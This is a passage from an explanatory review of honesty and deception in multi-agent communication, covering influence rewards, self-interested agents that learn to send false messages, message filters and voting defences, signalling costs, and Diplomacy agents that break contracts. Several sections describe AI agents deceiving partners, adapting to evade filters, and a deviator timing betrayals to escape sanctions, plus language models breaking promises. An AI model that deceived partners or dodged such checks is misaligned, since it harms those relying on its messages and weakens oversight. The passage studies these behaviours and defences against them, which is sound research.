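The summed error is the same for the even split and the exploited sender, so a designer who selects runs by this figure may pick either. The researchers suggest adding the squares of the two errors instead, which penalises a large error on one side. This favours the even split, but it still ranks exploitation above silence, because an exploited sender's squared error, b², stays below the 16,200 for silence until b reaches about 127 degrees. The sum of squares is useful for choosing among training settings but cannot detect exploitation by itself. The researchers acknowledge this and advise checking separately that both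 agents benefit.

That check compares each side's payoff with its own payoff under silence. The exploited sender would fail it because an error of 120 is worse than 90. But both sides can pass even when the receiver takes all the benefit of the compromise. If the receiver always hits its own target at b = 60, the sender's error is 60, so both sides still do better than under silence.

Signals can also fail the check without harming the shared task, as the honest light in the food example does. But such signals may not last. In *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024), two learning agents settled on communication only if both signaller and responder gained overall.

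In many populations, every agent both sends and receives, so an average per agent will not show who loses. The designer can instead compare payoffs by situation. For the foraging robots, for example, the designer would compare what robots already at the food gain or lose when others see their lights with what the searching robots gain.

A sender may also do worse than it would under silence because it is learning badly. The researchers reran the continuous game with the sender's network learning the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. Exploitation became much rarer, and the two errors were more evenly balanced even at b = 120. Total performance also improved at high levels of conflict. The agents' interests had not changed, so part of the sender's earlier loss came from its difficulty in adjusting its messages. The receiver could exploit the sender because the two networks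 were not equally good at learning their roles.

### Why a reward for influence may reward manipulation

Since receivers have to respond for a channel to be useful, a designer might reward senders for having influence. Jaques and colleagues tried this in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents gather apples for themselves. Each agent can gain in the short run by being selfish, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates. The part of the network that chose messages received the reward

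r = αe + βc,

where e is the reward from the game and c is the influence of the agent's last message on the others. To calculate c, the researchers compared the probabilities of each listener's actions after the actual message with the average over alternative messages.

Agents rewarded for influence learned faster than agents with the same channel but no such reward, and gathered more apples as a group for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting was α = 0, so the message policy learned from influence alone. This is good evidence that rewarding influence can get communication started when agents would otherwise ignore the channel.

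Jaques and colleagues also argue that influence through messages has to help the listener. Listeners are trained only on the game's reward and can ignore messages, so they should respond only if doing so earns them more. In support of this, agents that were influenced more often also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 training conditions. These correlations are weaker evidence than the group results, because influence and reward could both be higher in conditions where agents learn well for other reasons.

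*Emergent Communication under Competition* argues that more influence does not always mean better communication when interests conflict. In the food example, suppose the sender is honest on 51% of trips and the receiver always takes whichever option has the higher average reward. Following the light gives the receiver an average of 3.57, slightly more than the 3.5 it gets by guessing, so it follows every time. The sender's influence is then 1 bit, the same as if it were always honest. But the group total is only 12.04, compared with 14 when the sender is always honest and 12 when it sends no signal.

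The argument about listeners therefore holds, but it guarantees only a very small benefit. The sender gets 8.47 from the food, compared with 7 if it were honest, and its bonus for influence is the same in both cases. Measuring signalling would reveal the problem, because the light now carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about the food.

An influence reward can still discourage some dishonesty. If β is above 1.5 units of food per bit, an honest sender that receivers follow earns more (7 + β) than a sender they ignore (8.5). Jaques and colleagues expect repeated interaction to discourage lying because a liar eventually loses its influence, but they note that this may not hold if agents meet only once. The effect also depends on how quickly receivers learn, because a sender earns the full bonus for a false signal until receivers stop following it.

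Rewarding influence can hold a group back even when its members share the same interests. *PMIC* (2022) reports that agents trained only to increase the mutual information in their joint behaviour can get stuck cooperating in a mediocre way. Strengthening the existing pattern makes a better one harder to find, much as the clonal robots stayed with poison signals.

### Is competition the cause?

When a channel fails to help the group, the designer can test whether competition is the cause by retraining the agents with a fully shared reward, which removes any advantage from misleading a partner. If the channel then helps, conflicting interests probably caused the failure, but if it still doesn't, they cannot be the whole explanation.

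The test needs four populations, two with individual rewards and two with shared rewards, with the channel available to one of each pair. Sharing a reward can make learning harder, because each agent's own contribution becomes a smaller part of the score. The designer should therefore compare the channel's effect under each kind of reward, not just the final totals. Floreano and colleagues' experiment had this structure. The harm that lights did to unrelated robots disappeared under colony selection, which suggests that conflict was the cause.

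Other failures persist under a shared reward. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) explains one of them with a simple model. A speaker can either signal or do another job worth u to the team. The listener guesses which of n states is true, and a correct guess is worth 1. The best team without signals earns α = u + 1/n. Perfect communication earns 1, so it is better if α is below 1. But a team that is just starting to communicate will be selected only if its listener guesses correctly more than a fraction α of the time when the speaker signals.

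For example, with u = 0.4 and four states, α is 0.65. A new code that is right 60% of the time is far more accurate than guessing (25%), but it does worse than silence. So selection will not build up the code in small steps, even though a perfect code would earn 1.

Cope and McBurney tested whether imitation could help agents overcome this barrier. Two agents on a grid had to stand on the same square as a resource to collect it, and they shared the reward. The resources sometimes emitted signals, so agents had a reason to learn to respond to them. In some runs, the agents could emit the same signals as the resources and so summon their partner.

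The researchers evolved agents with and without the opportunity to imitate, and 7 out of 10 runs failed to converge in each condition. A conflict of interest cannot explain these failures, because the agents were always on the same team. Imitation clearly helped in the successful runs, but there were only three in each condition.

The reinforcement learning runs used a larger grid with five resource signals, and all of them succeeded. Agents that could imitate one of the signals ended with the highest average reward (11.90). Agents whose signals were all shared with the resources improved first but averaged 8.51 by the end. Agents that could not imitate averaged 9.84, but with a standard deviation of 7.92, so their difference from either group may be due to chance.

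In the runs with one shared signal, agents imitated the resource more as their performance began to rise, and less once it levelled off. The researchers suggest that imitation helps communication get started but later causes confusion, because a listener cannot tell a partner from a resource. Since the agents share a reward, the sender gains nothing by harming its partner, so giving the signal for food where there is none is not deception, though it might look that way to someone who saw only the signal.

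Agents can earn a perfect score under a shared reward even when their communication is flawed. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents that took turns as sender and receiver but could not see each other's surroundings or actions. Some pairs always succeeded even though the two agents interpreted the same signal differently. In the food example, red could mean left when A sends it and right when B sends it, and the receiver would still go the correct way each time.

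This works until a third agent, C, arrives and hears red from both A and B. In the experiments, agents with such mismatched readings could not coordinate successfully with new partners. Populations of at least three agents that all interacted with one another avoided the problem. If C has only one reading of red and has to understand both A and B, then A and B must use red in the same way. A designer who expects the group's membership to change should therefore test agents with new partners, even if the original group performs perfectly.

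Messages that make no sense to an observer may reflect the task rather than conflict between the agents or an attempt to hide anything. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a receiver has to pick the sender's object out of a set of candidates, a code can be optimal even if the objects that share a message have nothing in common. With two candidates and an ideal receiver, success depends only on how evenly the sender spreads the objects across its messages, because an even spread makes it least likely that both candidates have the same message. If the receiver instead has to reconstruct the object, the paper shows that, under mild assumptions, every optimal code groups similar objects together.

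### Reading the results together

The table lists common patterns and the most likely explanation for each. "Control" means the population trained without the channel.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Total above the control, and both sides gain | Useful signals that neither side has a reason to block |
| Total above the control, but one side loses | Useful signals that the losing side may learn to suppress |
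| Total equal to the control, and messages carry little information | Suppression, or a code that never developed |
| Messages carry information, but receivers do not respond | A by-product of the network's design, redundant information or lost trust |
| Total below the control, but it rises when messages are scrambled | Signals that mislead receivers |
| Total below the control, and it falls further when messages are scrambled | Dependence on a poor code |
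| The fault disappears under a shared reward | Conflicting interests |
| The fault remains under a shared reward | A learning failure, possibly alongside a conflict |
| The group does well, but new partners fail | Mismatched readings or a code that only the original members know |

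## Testing the group with a self-interested member

Agents that share a reward can develop an effective code and still be vulnerable to a member with a different goal. To test this, a designer can replace one member of a trained group with an agent that learns only for its own benefit, then compare everyone's payoffs before and after. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) applies this test to teams of simulated agents that move around a grid and send each other learned messages.

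### How the agents passed messages

Each agent saw only its own surroundings. It used a neural network to turn what it saw into a list of numbers, and sent this message to every agent within range. Receivers added up their neighbours' messages and passed the result on, so information could also arrive from agents several links away.

Suppose X is a table with one agent's message in each row, and S is a table that records which agents can reach each other directly. The agents then receive SX after one link, S²X after two, and so on. The network multiplies each of these by a table of learned weights, H, and adds the results:

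X′ = XH₀ + SXH₁ + S²XH₂ + …

Another network chose each agent's move from that agent's row of X′. The numbers had no predefined meaning. Training could trace the effect of a receiver's move back to the messages that influenced it and adjust the sender's network accordingly.

### What one member gained and the others lost

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a team of agents to follow a single shared policy that maximised the sum of their rewards. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained it on its own reward alone, while the other agents' networks stayed fixed. It could adjust its moves and its messages, but it received no reward for harming the others. Finally, they resumed training the other agents with the self-interested one present.

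The researchers used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored a grid with obstacles, and an agent earned a point for entering a cell that no agent had visited. The second task was a split version of the first, in which the agents started in one half of the grid and earned points only in the other half, which they could reach through a single gap. In the path-planning task, 16 agents moved around a warehouse-like grid, and each earned a point for every time step it spent at its own goal. No two agents could occupy the same cell, so they had to avoid blocking one another.

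The table gives the average return per agent over 100 episodes.

| Task and agents | Cooperative team | Self-interested agent cannot send | Self-interested agent sends | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: cooperators | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage: self-interested agent | n/a | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage: cooperators | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage: self-interested agent | n/a | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
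| Path planning: cooperators | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning: self-interested agent | n/a | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks, and lowered the cooperators' returns in all three. The messages were therefore deceptive in the sense used here, although the agent had learned only to pursue its own reward.

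The effect on the whole group varied much more. In the path-planning task, the total return of all 16 agents is about 438 when the self-interested agent is silent and 171 when it sends messages, a fall of 61%. In the coverage task, the total falls only from 339 to 332, and in the split version it stays at 265. These episodes were probably long enough for the agents to visit most of the cells either way, so the messages mainly changed who got the points.

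But the shared task was to cover the grid quickly, and the final total does not measure speed. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) used a similar coverage task and also measured progress after 58 steps, when six ideal agents would just have finished. By then, a team with a self-interested sender had covered 64% as much as a fully cooperative team. A designer who counted only the cells visited by the end could have missed most of the harm.

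Blumenkamp and Prorok placed the self-interested agent in a separate half of the grid, where it could still communicate with the team but not compete with it for cells. Its messages then made no difference to anyone's performance.

A short test might not reveal the problem. In the coverage task, the self-interested agent trained for 40 million steps, compared with 20 million for the original team. In the other two tasks, it trained for more than twice as long as the team.

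### What the messages showed

To find out what the agents were sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperator's observations from its messages. They applied it to all the agents and scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1. In their examples, reconstructions from cooperators' messages scored 0.82 in the coverage task, 0.66 in the split version and 1.00 in path planning, while those from the self-interested agent's messages scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32. When decoded as a cooperator's would be, the self-interested agent's messages misrepresented the cells it had visited or the goal it was heading for.

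A low score could also mean that the agent was using a different code. The researchers therefore reconstructed each agent's estimate of the area the whole team had covered from the information it had after combining all its messages. When the self-interested agent could send messages, the cooperators' scores fell from 0.84 to 0.38 in one set of examples and from 0.93 to 0.42 in another. This is stronger evidence of deception because it shows that the messages distorted the receivers' estimates.

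### Whether the team recovers

The cooperators recovered most of their losses after retraining. Their returns reached 91% of the fully cooperative level in the coverage task, 96% in the split version and 93% in path planning. They did about as well as when the self-interested agent could not send messages, but that agent earned less than it had without sending them.

This required another round of training with the self-interested agent present, and the result may not last. An agent whose messages have stopped working has good reason to change them, as the sender in the food example does once receivers start interpreting its messages the opposite way. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work, so their result shows that a team can learn to cope with a particular sender, but not whether it could cope with one that keeps learning.

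Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, repeated the coverage experiment with the original code and also found that the self-interested agent gained from access to the channel at the team's expense. When they made it send correct messages, the team did about as well as when it sent nothing, so most of the damage came from the false messages rather than the agent's presence. They kept the self-interested agent's policy fixed during retraining.

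More recent work finds similar weaknesses in other systems. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sender to reduce the team's reward, a harsher test than adding a member that merely ignores that reward. In a StarCraft II battle, one team's win rate fell from 81.2% to 27.8%. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a relay task in which one generative agent tells another how much each target is worth. The first agent often shifted the values slightly, reporting a 2 as a 1 or the reverse, so that the second would leave it the better targets. This result resembles the earlier one but does not replicate it, because the agents and the task are different.

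### Why receivers trained with cooperators are exposed

During the original training, every message came from a cooperator that used the same code, so doubting a message never increased a receiver's reward, and receivers had no incentive to learn to do it. In the food example, a receiver that has met only honest senders would keep following the light after the sender switched to false signals, and would do worse than a receiver that had never learned to use the light.

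A group can score highly when all its members cooperate and still be vulnerable to a self-interested one. Better communication may make it more vulnerable by leading agents to rely more on what others tell them. When agents' messages are added together, one member can also affect many receivers, including some it cannot reach directly.

### Retraining, filtering and voting

Designers can protect receivers by retraining them with misleading senders or by teaching them to detect and discount suspect messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) combined the two in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*. Their filter estimates which messages are false, then tries to reconstruct what the sender would normally have said. They tested it against a sender trained to lower the team's reward.

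In a hunting game, false messages reduced the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter restored the return almost to its original level. In a traffic game, false messages lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. But when Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the sender adapt to it, the hunting team's return fell again, by about 30% in the first version and 20% in the second.

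They then trained the filter against a growing collection of senders, each of which had learned to exploit the filters trained so far. The expected return rose modestly in all six settings they compared. In the hunting game, it rose from 40.7 to 41.8 in one version and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the other. Training against varied senders therefore helps, but it does not guarantee protection against a new one.

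Mitchell and colleagues used a filter that needs no examples of false messages. Agents close to each other should see similar surroundings, so a receiver can check whether their messages are consistent and give less weight to those that are not. The filter did not noticeably reduce performance in a fully cooperative team. With a self-interested agent that had trained without the filter, it raised the team's early coverage from 64% to 92% of the cooperative level. When the agent had trained against the filter, coverage was 80% of that level.

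The researchers explain that no filter can be perfect because a capable sender can make its false messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. A filter that accepts all honest messages must therefore also accept some false ones. The filter can still limit the damage by forcing the sender to stay close to the truth.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried a cruder defence, replacing the sum of the messages with their median to limit the effect of extreme values. Even without a self-interested member, the team's performance fell to 71% of the normal level, only slightly better than with no communication. The median had also removed most of the honest information, because when one agent sees something the others do not, its message looks like an outlier.

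Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, instead had each receiver choose an action based on each of many small subsets of its messages, then take the most common choice. They prove that this limits the influence of false messages if those are a minority, the subsets are suitably small, and the honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions. Voting cannot help the receiver in the food example because there is only one informed sender.

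Ma and colleagues compared both this method and Xue and colleagues' filter with their own approach, which retrains the team while blocking the channels it relies on most. The table shows their results for one of the two communication systems they tested, averaged over four tasks.

| Defence | Success with normal messages | Success with a sender trained to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35% |
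| Voting over subsets | 88% | 43% |
| Detecting and reconstructing messages | 86% | 40% |
| Retraining with key channels blocked | 89% | 65% |

The filter slightly lowered normal performance because it sometimes altered correct messages. Retraining with blocked channels did best in both conditions, probably because the agents learned not to depend on any single source. However, this is the researchers' own method, and success with it still fell by 24 percentage points when the harmful sender was present.

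Receivers can also judge senders by what they do. Piazza and Behzadan had each agent report its observations directly. A receiver then compared the sender's next move with the move it would have made in that situation, and trusted the sender less if they differed. This check still worked after the team had retrained, whereas a filter based on the old messages failed because the team's code had changed. But the check distrusted cooperators more often than it trusted the self-interested agent. It also works only if agents can see each other's moves and know how a cooperator would act.

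All these defences have drawbacks. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* that methods for identifying malicious messages typically add communication stages and increase the resources needed for training and deployment. A designer should therefore test a defence both with and without a misleading member, and let the sender adapt to the defence before trusting the result.

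### Following a misleading strategy over generations

Replacing one member shows how much a misleading agent can gain and how much harm it can do. It does not show whether such agents would become common, because none of the self-interested agents in these experiments reproduced. A strategy that benefits one agent in a group of six may benefit each of three agents much less, since misleading agents can also mislead each other and give receivers more reason to adapt.

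An invasion test would introduce a rare misleading strategy into an evolving population and track its share over generations. The designer could find a strong candidate by retraining a copy of one member on its own reward, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did. The designer would then give the copy's network weights to about 1% of the population as a heritable genome and let evolution continue with the usual level of selection, group composition and mutation rate.

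In the food example, if offspring are proportional to food and all receivers keep trusting the light, a false sender gets 10 and an honest one 7, so the ratio of false to honest senders grows by a factor of 10/7 each generation. Starting from 1%, false senders make up 5.7% after five generations and just over half after 13. The average group total falls only from 14 to about 13.8 in the first five generations, so the share of false senders is a much earlier warning sign than the food count.

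While the strategy is rare, chance can eliminate it despite its advantage. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution with these averages, a single false sender's line dies out about 47% of the time. With ten false senders in a population of 1,000, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 1 in 2,000. The designer should therefore introduce several copies and repeat the test.

Three controls would help to explain the result:

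- Some runs should introduce ordinary members with a heritable label, to show how much a share changes by chance.
- In others, the invaders should keep their behaviour but have their messages silenced. If they still spread, their advantage comes from something other than signalling.
- The designer should also compare runs in which receivers can evolve with runs in which they cannot, to see whether growing distrust stops the invasion.

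Mutation and recombination will gradually change the invaders' genomes, so the designer should track how their descendants signal as well as how many there are. The designer should also record how receivers respond, what each side gains compared with silence, and the group total in a population evolved without the channel.

If the misleading strategy keeps disappearing while the labelled ordinary members do not, the population resists that strategy, though another might still succeed. If its share rises and then levels off, honest and misleading senders may be able to coexist, and the designer can use the group total to judge whether the channel is still worth having. If the share rises and falls repeatedly, the designer needs to average the results over several cycles. If the strategy takes over, the reverse test is worth running, with a few honest senders placed among misleading ones. In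 the food example, honest senders could not return.

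## Changing the incentives so that honest signals last

In the food example, honesty would be the better strategy if the pair were scored as a group or if their relatedness were above 3/7. But some agents have to stay different and keep separate scores. For these agents, the designer can make sending a signal reduce the sender's score, punish lies, or let the agents meet often enough that honesty benefits them.

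### How much a signal has to cost

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest only if they are a burden to produce. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because a weak peacock could not bear the burden of growing one. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* notes that the idea remained contested until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model from which he concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

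John Maynard Smith illustrated the principle with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after a dying soldier who supposedly gave his water to another wounded man. A donor holds something it cannot divide, such as a piece of food. A beneficiary knows whether its own need is severe or mild, and can signal before the donor decides whether to give. The beneficiary has a fitness of 1 if it gets the food. Otherwise, its fitness falls by a = 0.8 if its need is severe and b = 0.3 if its need is mild. Giving lowers the donor's fitness by d = 0.3. Their relatedness is r = 0.5, so each counts half of the other's fitness as its own. Signalling lowers the beneficiary's fitness by c, whatever the donor does.

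If the need is severe, the donor gains 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through its relative by giving and loses 0.3, so it prefers to give. If the need is mild, it gains only 0.15 and prefers to keep the food. The beneficiary wants the food in both cases, after allowing for half of the donor's loss. The food is worth 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 to it when its need is severe and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 when its need is mild. If the donor gives only in response to a signal, the beneficiary will signal honestly when

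b − rd < c < a − rd, or 0.15 < c < 0.65.

A beneficiary in mild need also signals below this range, and above it even one in severe need would lose more by signalling than it would gain from the food.

Honest signals can still leave the pair worse off. If the donor would otherwise keep the food, each honest signal raises the pair's total fitness by a − d − c = 0.5 − c, so a signal with c between 0.5 and 0.65 is honest but lowers the total. The pair does not need signals if severe need occurs more than 60% of the time, because the donor then does better to give without a signal than to keep the food, and a signal only adds a fitness loss of c. Above two thirds, both sides do worse with honest signals than with unconditional giving, even counting their relative's fitness. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann made the general point in the 1990s and asked how evolution would move a population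 from silence to a signalling system that is worse for everyone.

Signals may remain partly honest even when sending one lowers the sender's payoff too little to keep them fully honest. Suppose signalling lowers the payoff by c = 0.1, and severe and mild need are equally common. In one mixed equilibrium, beneficiaries in severe need always signal, those in mild need signal two thirds of the time, and donors respond to two thirds of signals. A beneficiary in mild need then expects to gain 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1 from signalling, which equals c. Beneficiaries in severe need send 60% of the signals, which makes the donor indifferent between giving and keeping. Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman found that a mixed equilibrium can be more likely to evolve than the honest one under some conditions, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) note in *Maynard Smith revisited*.

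Reducing the fitness that senders lose by signalling therefore does not always benefit the group. In this example, the partly honest equilibrium raises total fitness by 0.083 per encounter compared with silence, while honest signals that reduce the sender's fitness by just over 0.15 raise the total by almost 0.175. A designer who makes signalling less demanding to save resources may lose more from the resulting dishonesty than the change saves.

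### Does an honest sender have to pay?

The lower limit of 0.15 applies to beneficiaries in mild need, who would be lying if they signalled. It also applies to those in severe need only because the game sets the same cost for everyone. If the cost could depend on need, honesty would require it to be above 0.15 in mild need and below 0.65 in severe need. An honest signal could then have no cost or even earn a bonus. Older models of begging assumed that a signal's cost did not depend on the sender's condition. *One problem, too many solutions* identifies this assumption as crucial to one well-known result about the cost of honest signalling for offspring.

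Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalise this to signals and responses that vary continuously. Let z be the amount a sender asks for, ẑ the amount the receiver would give if it knew the truth, and B(z) the sender's benefit. The sender asks for exactly ẑ if its payoff also includes a term of the form

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

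B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and ε is a positive number. The middle terms cancel the sender's gain from asking for a little more. D is what an honest sender gains, or loses if D is negative. It can take any value because it is the same for every request the sender could make in a given state, so it does not affect which request is best. Számadó and colleagues conclude that the handicap principle is wrong as a general explanation of honesty.

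The scout robot shows what this means for a designer. The scout wanted 0.05 more workers than its site needed, which limited it to three coarse messages. Suppose the designer charges it 0.1 per unit of workers requested. Its loss from requesting z for a site that needs m is then

(z − m − 0.05)² + 0.1z,

which is smallest at z = m. The scout now reports every site exactly, and nobody has to check its reports. But it pays 0.05 on average, so its average loss rises from 0.018 in the three-message equilibrium to 0.053. The designer can fix this by giving every scout a flat refund of 0.05. Scouts at poor sites then come out ahead and scouts at rich sites still pay, but all of them remain honest because asking for more still costs more. The designer does need to know the scout's bias in order to set the price.

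Biologists struggle to test whether animals do worse by lying than by signalling honestly, because animals at an honest equilibrium rarely lie. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, a study of nestling birds, notes that researchers may have to make chicks beg at deceptive levels to detect the harm, but full chicks do not beg voluntarily. A designer can test this much more easily by making an agent send a false signal and comparing its payoff with that of an honest copy.

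Signals can also be honest without burdening the sender if they are impossible to fake. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, describes Magnus Enquist's distinction between signals that an animal chooses and signals that a physical constraint makes reliable, such as toad and stag calls that reveal body size. A designer could get the same effect by wiring a robot's light directly to its food sensor. However, the robots would no longer evolve the signal, and a robot might learn to feed in ways that do not trigger the sensor.

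### What learning agents did in the Sidney game

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested the game with Q-learning. The beneficiary could stay silent, send a weak signal that lowered its chance of survival by 25%, or send a strong signal that lowered it by 75%. Each agent's reward was its own survival plus r times its partner's. They trained 1,000 pairs for each setting, and each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 at random. The table shows how often each agent learned the strategy the researchers expected, with the learning settings that worked best.

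| Relatedness | Donor's survival after giving | Expected strategies | Beneficiary never signals | Donor acts as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No signal, keep | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | No signal, give | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | No signal, give | 82.4% | 48.2% |

Maynard Smith designed the game to demonstrate honest signalling, but that was not the usual result in any setting. The agents also did not behave as the researchers predicted. In the second setting, more than half of the beneficiaries did not learn to stay silent permanently, even though donors almost always gave anyway. In the third, giving was only slightly better than keeping, and 38.5% of donors alternated between the two.

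Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, but their experiment cannot establish this. The beneficiary's probability of being thirsty was either 0 or 1, so its need never changed during a run and the donor had nothing to learn from a signal. Even if need had varied, the donor's best act in each of the three settings would have been the same whether or not the beneficiary was thirsty. The learning rule may have been another obstacle, since the paper describes each agent as basing its choice on what both did in the previous round. A donor that learned this way could not respond to the current signal.

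Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. It compares signalling with silence while holding the donor's action fixed, so a costly signal can only be a waste. In an honest equilibrium, however, the donor's action depends on the signal. The experiment does support the more modest claim that agents tend to abandon signals that give the receiver no useful information. Montes-Gonzalez's robots with the compass also showed this.

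### Fining a sender that lies

Penalizing every signal cannot help in the food example. It works for beneficiaries and scouts because they gain from a response, and gain more when the need is real. The food sender never gains from attracting others, so the penalty would only give it another reason not to signal. The designer can instead penalize only false signals.

An honest sender gets 7 and a trusted liar gets 10, so the expected fine for lying has to exceed 3. If the designer catches only 20% of lies, the fine itself has to exceed 15. If the designer also fines 5% of honest signals by mistake, the fine has to exceed 3/(0.20 − 0.05) = 20, and an honest sender loses at least 1 on average to mistaken fines.

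Even a perfect fine does not produce honest signals, because the sender can switch off the light and get 8.5. The designer also has to prevent silence, for example by requiring the sender to show a colour on every trip. A sender that picks colours at random would then be wrong half the time, and an expected fine above 3 per false signal makes this worse for it than honesty too. The total rises to 14, but the sender gets 1.5 less than it would without a channel, so it would gain by getting around the rule. Noukhovitch and colleagues' change to the negotiation game also worked partly by making silence less attractive.

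Fines are harder to define when the agents invent the code, because the designer must either decide what a red light means or judge each signal by its effect. The designer could avoid setting meanings in advance by fining the sender whenever a receiver follows its light to an empty site. But then the sender would also be fined when a receiver misread an honest light and went to an empty site.

Rewarding honesty may be easier than punishing lies. Suppose the receiver gives the sender 3.2 units of food each time the light leads it to a meal. An honest sender gets 10.2, more than it gets from deception or silence, and the receiver keeps 3.8, more than it gets by guessing. Any reward between 3 and 3.5 works. But a receiver that has already eaten gains nothing by giving the reward, so someone has to enforce the agreement. Receivers can also punish cheating. *Real‐time social selection maintains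 honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, lists punishment by receivers as one way cheating might harm the cheater.

### Meeting again and exchanging roles

If the same two agents meet repeatedly, the receiver can threaten to ignore a sender that lies. The threat fails in the food example when the roles are fixed, because the sender gets more per trip from being ignored (8.5) than from being honest (7).

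The threat works if either agent is equally likely to be the sender on each trip. Under honesty, each agent gets 7 whichever role it has. Under silence, it averages (8.5 + 3.5)/2 = 6. A sender that lies now gains 3 at once but loses 1 on every later trip if its partner responds with lasting silence. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next trip relative to the current one. Honesty is then worthwhile when

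3 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.75.

If δ is the chance that the pair will meet again, 0.75 means an average of four trips in total. The agents also have to punish silence. Otherwise, an agent could keep quiet as sender and still use its partner's signals as receiver, which would earn it 7.75 per trip.

The roles do not have to be exactly balanced. An agent that is the sender on 60% of trips still gets 0.5 more per trip from honesty than from silence, so it stays honest if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. At 70%, that advantage disappears, so the agent won't stay honest however patient it is.

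Permanent silence is a harsh punishment if agents sometimes make mistakes. If one trip in 20 produces an accidental false signal, a pair stops communicating after 20 trips on average. A shorter punishment loses less communication, and with δ at 0.9, four trips of silence are enough to deter a lie. Agents must also be able to recognise each other, and they must not know which trip will be the last. A sender has no reason to be honest on a known last trip, so the receiver will ignore it then. The threat of silence therefore can't deter a lie on the trip before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trip.

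### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers have also tested these ideas in the board game Diplomacy, a much more complicated setting. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no agreement is binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them two protocols for agreeing on contracts. Two players could agree not to attack each other on the next turn under one protocol, and on the exact moves both would make under the other.

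When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. The researchers then introduced deviators, which accepted contracts but could break them. The more capable kind chose its best move assuming that its partner would keep the contract. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents ignored a deviator for the rest of the game. Others sanctioned it by choosing moves that maximised their own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's. Ignoring deviators greatly reduced their advantage, and sanctions worked even better. When most players imposed sanctions, deviators won less often than the players that sanctioned them. Unlike the food sender, a Diplomacy player is hurt by being ignored, because every player both makes and benefits from agreements.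 Agents that exchange roles are in a similar position.

The researchers then gave a deviator two thresholds that determined when it would break its first contract, and tuned them against six sanctioning agents. The tuned deviator waited until the immediate gain was large and its opponents had little power left to retaliate. It kept 99.8% of its contracts under the non-aggression protocol and 99.7% under the other protocol, and still won 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the sanctioning agents. When it did break a contract, it did so on average on turn 82 of 101 under the non-aggression protocol and turn 93 of 110 under the other.

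Sanctions therefore made communication almost entirely truthful without removing the incentive to lie near the end of the game. Punishing also sets back the agent that does it, and the researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents is not quite at equilibrium, because its members may gain by ceasing to punish or by breaking contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen cooperation. The experiment did not test whether a tendency to punish would evolve, since the researchers built it in and kept the underlying networks fixed. The contracts also had set meanings, so the agents did not have to develop a code.

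In later work on Diplomacy, agents communicate in ordinary language. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that lies by Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, have to be rare to be effective, since each one makes the other player less trusting. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that language models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises on average, although these figures are preliminary, come from eight games per model, and include failures to act as well as direct violations. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of reward to flag proposals likely to be deceptive. A designer who wants to penalize lying needs such a detector, ideally one that works before the victim has lost anything.

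### Can a population reach good outcomes when some agents deceive?

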